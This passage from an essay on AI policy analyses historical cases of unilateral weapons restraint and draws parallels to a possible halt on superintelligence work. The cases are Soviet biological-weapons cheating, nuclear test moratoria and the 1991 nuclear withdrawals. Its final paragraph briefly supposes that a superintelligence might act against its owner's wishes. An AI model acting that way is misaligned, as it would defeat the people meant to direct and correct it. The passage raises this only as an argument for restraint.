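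Soviet leaders continued the deception even during Gorbachev's reforms. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that the foreign and defence ministers discussed hiding the programme, and that Gorbachev received a memo on it in May 1990. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between then and July 1991 when American and British officials, including President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher, unsuccessfully pressed Gorbachev or his foreign minister to close it.

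This is the clearest case of a closed state exploiting an open one by cheating, but American restraint may not have caused the Soviet expansion. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the decision to expand largely to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist, wanted the Soviet Union to catch up with Western genetics and saw that the military would pay for it. He supposedly said that the party would never fund ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas is not certain that the quotation is genuine. The other man, General Yefim Smirnov, ran the existing biological weapons programme and needed a reason to keep it.

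Some officials in the Soviet defence ministry already thought that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision might have strengthened their view, because the United States had said that biological weapons were not militarily useful. Smirnov probably answered that the Americans were lying and had moved their work to companies and universities. The KGB told scientists in the programme the same thing. When the Soviet health minister visited a former American weapons site in August 1972, he complained that his tour was superficial.

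The United States made this distrust worse. Leitenberg recounts that the FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to send messages claiming that the United States had secretly kept its offensive programme. White House and CIA officials learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

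Experts are unsure how much harm this did. After interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the messages had not affected the decision to violate the convention. But he and Zilinskas wrote in their history that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme (quoted in Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). It at least gave Smirnov's side a useful argument. An American government that stopped work on superintelligence would need to be sure that none of its agencies was telling China that the work continued.

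The Soviet programme began in 1928, long before the American one. Leitenberg found that nearly all of its research after 1972 followed paths visible in American work from before 1969. If the United States had kept its programme, Soviet scientists would have had more to copy, and Smirnov would have had a better case for funding. The Soviet Union continued despite American restraint, and it probably would have continued if the United States had raced.

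The United States is widely thought to have lost little militarily by giving up biological weapons. It kept its nuclear weapons, so it could still retaliate against a biological attack. Biological weapons are slow to act, depend on the weather, and can spread back to the attacker's own side. The Soviet Union also gained no bargaining power from its programme, because it denied that the programme existed. Its bombs and spray systems could reach no part of the continental United States except Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence that it had biological warheads for intercontinental missiles.

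This judgement needs two qualifications. First, the same systems could have reached Europe and China, so America's allies and its troops abroad carried much of the risk of American restraint. South Korea, Japan or Taiwan might be in a similar position if the United States stopped AI development alone. Second, *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a mass scale. It describes Nixon's renunciation as partly an attempt to mislead poorer countries into thinking these weapons weren't worth having. The Soviet violation did the United States little harm in part because the two countries never fought a major war.

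### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an agreement. Gorbachev responded eight days later with similar cuts. He also declared a one-year halt to nuclear testing, and the US Congress passed a law halting American tests the following year. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russian state, confirmed and extended Gorbachev's promises.

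These exchanges, known as the presidential nuclear initiatives, removed thousands of warheads from service much faster than a treaty could have, but they did not provide for inspections. American officials have since accused Russia of breaking some of its promises, and other governments have no reliable way to count the Russian weapons that remain.

The US military already wanted to get rid of some of the weapons that Bush gave up. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* reports that a Joint Staff study had recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells because they were expensive and unreliable, and more accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete. The attempted coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 had also convinced Bush that instability made the Soviet arsenal dangerous. According to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*,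 Soviet leaders responded immediately and positively, for reasons similar to Washington's.

The United States also hedged by keeping a significant share of its warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage, as civilian officials in the Pentagon had insisted. It did not decide to retire them until 2010. If the Soviet Union had ignored Bush's offer, the United States would have lost some old artillery shells but would still have had an enormous strategic arsenal.

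### The cases compared

| Case | What the state gave up | How the rival responded | When the response was known | Cost to the state that held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Nothing, since Truman rejected restraint | The Soviet Union built the bomb | Its first test came in 1953 | None. On York's account, waiting would have been militarily safe |
| Soviet test halt, March 1958 | All tests, just after a series | The United States and Britain kept testing | Within weeks | A few months without tests |
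| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | All tests | The Soviet Union matched it, then resumed | At once | Almost eight months' delay in atmospheric testing |
| Kennedy's halt, 1963 | Atmospheric tests | The Soviet Union agreed to a treaty | 45 days | Very little, since underground tests continued |
| Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985–87 | All tests | The United States kept testing | At once | Almost 19 months without tests |
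| Biological weapons, 1969 | The whole offensive programme | The Soviet Union signed a treaty and secretly expanded its programme | Almost 18 years for the full picture | Little for the United States, more risk for its allies |
| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Ground-launched and most naval tactical weapons | The Soviet Union made similar cuts | 8 days | Very little |

### Did rivals exploit restraint?

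In the six cases other than the hydrogen bomb, the rival at first matched the restraint in three and carried on in three. One of the matching halts ended with a surprise series of tests. Someone who expects rivals to exploit restraint can point to that case and the three in which the rival carried on, although "exploit" is a strong word for some of them. When Gorbachev stopped testing, for example, the United States continued a programme it already wanted rather than speeding up in response.

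The record gives weaker support to the idea that restraint binds democracies and leaves closed states free. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing first in 1958 and alone in 1985, and the United States kept testing both times. But the Soviet Union also signed the ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme in violation of it, which the United States did not do. A state's openness seems to have affected its ability to cheat in secret more than its willingness to hold back.

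Rivals were most likely to respond well when they wanted the same thing. In 1963 both sides wanted to end fallout and calm a dangerous rivalry, and in 1991 both wanted to get rid of old weapons that could fall into the wrong hands. In terms of the two games, these states were in a trust dilemma or a situation where cooperation was easier. Gorbachev's moratorium failed because Reagan's government preferred to test even if the Soviet Union did not. A unilateral first step can show a rival that restraint is possible, but these cases give little reason to think it changes what the rival wants.

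A rival also has to believe that the restraint is real. Soviet officials suspected a trick after Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, even though his decision was public and American journalists watched the destruction of the stockpile. Sakharov thought Stalin's government would also have suspected a trick if the United States had decided against building the hydrogen bomb in 1950. Some Chinese officials and commentators reacted similarly to Amodei's slowdown proposal, which they saw as a way to contain China. A halt to nuclear testing was easier to believe because each side could detect the other's explosions.

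### Was restraint cheap?

In all six cases, the state that held back survived without serious harm, whether or not its rival also held back. The simplest explanation is that the state gave up something of limited value and kept its nuclear deterrent. The cases fit this explanation better than the claim that restraint leads to disaster when a rival exploits it.

But the six cases cannot separate the two parts of this explanation, because every state still had a large nuclear arsenal and none gave up a decisive weapon. Governments also tend to choose restraint when they expect to lose little by it, so a list of voluntary restraints will consist mostly of cases in which they had little to lose. Bush could withdraw artillery shells partly because his generals thought them obsolete, while Truman refused to hold back on the weapon that seemed to matter most.

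The sample is also very small. Even if each attempt had carried a 30% chance of disaster, all six would have ended safely about 12% of the time. The cases are not independent, since all six involved the same two superpowers and five concerned nuclear weapons.

These cases suggest that a state can limit its losses by keeping the ability to recover. The United States was able to resume underground nuclear tests two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, but took almost eight months to resume atmospheric tests. The biological weapons case is more worrying because the violation stayed largely hidden for 18 years. That delay was tolerable while nuclear weapons could still deter an attack, but even 18 months might be too long if a hidden AI project could produce a decisive advantage.

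Of these cases, only the hydrogen bomb tests the fear behind the objection to a superintelligence taboo, and only through York's estimate of what would have happened if the United States had waited. On that estimate, officials greatly exaggerated the danger of waiting because they judged the new weapon as if they didn't already have a large arsenal. American officials could be making the same mistake about superintelligence if nuclear deterrents would survive it, as Fearon argues. If superintelligence could defeat those deterrents, the parallel would fail, because a country that waited could no longer rely on its old weapons.

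The risk that a superintelligence would act against its owner's wishes also favours restraint. A finished hydrogen bomb posed no such risk, so in 1950 a government could reasonably believe that having the weapon first was safer than having it second.
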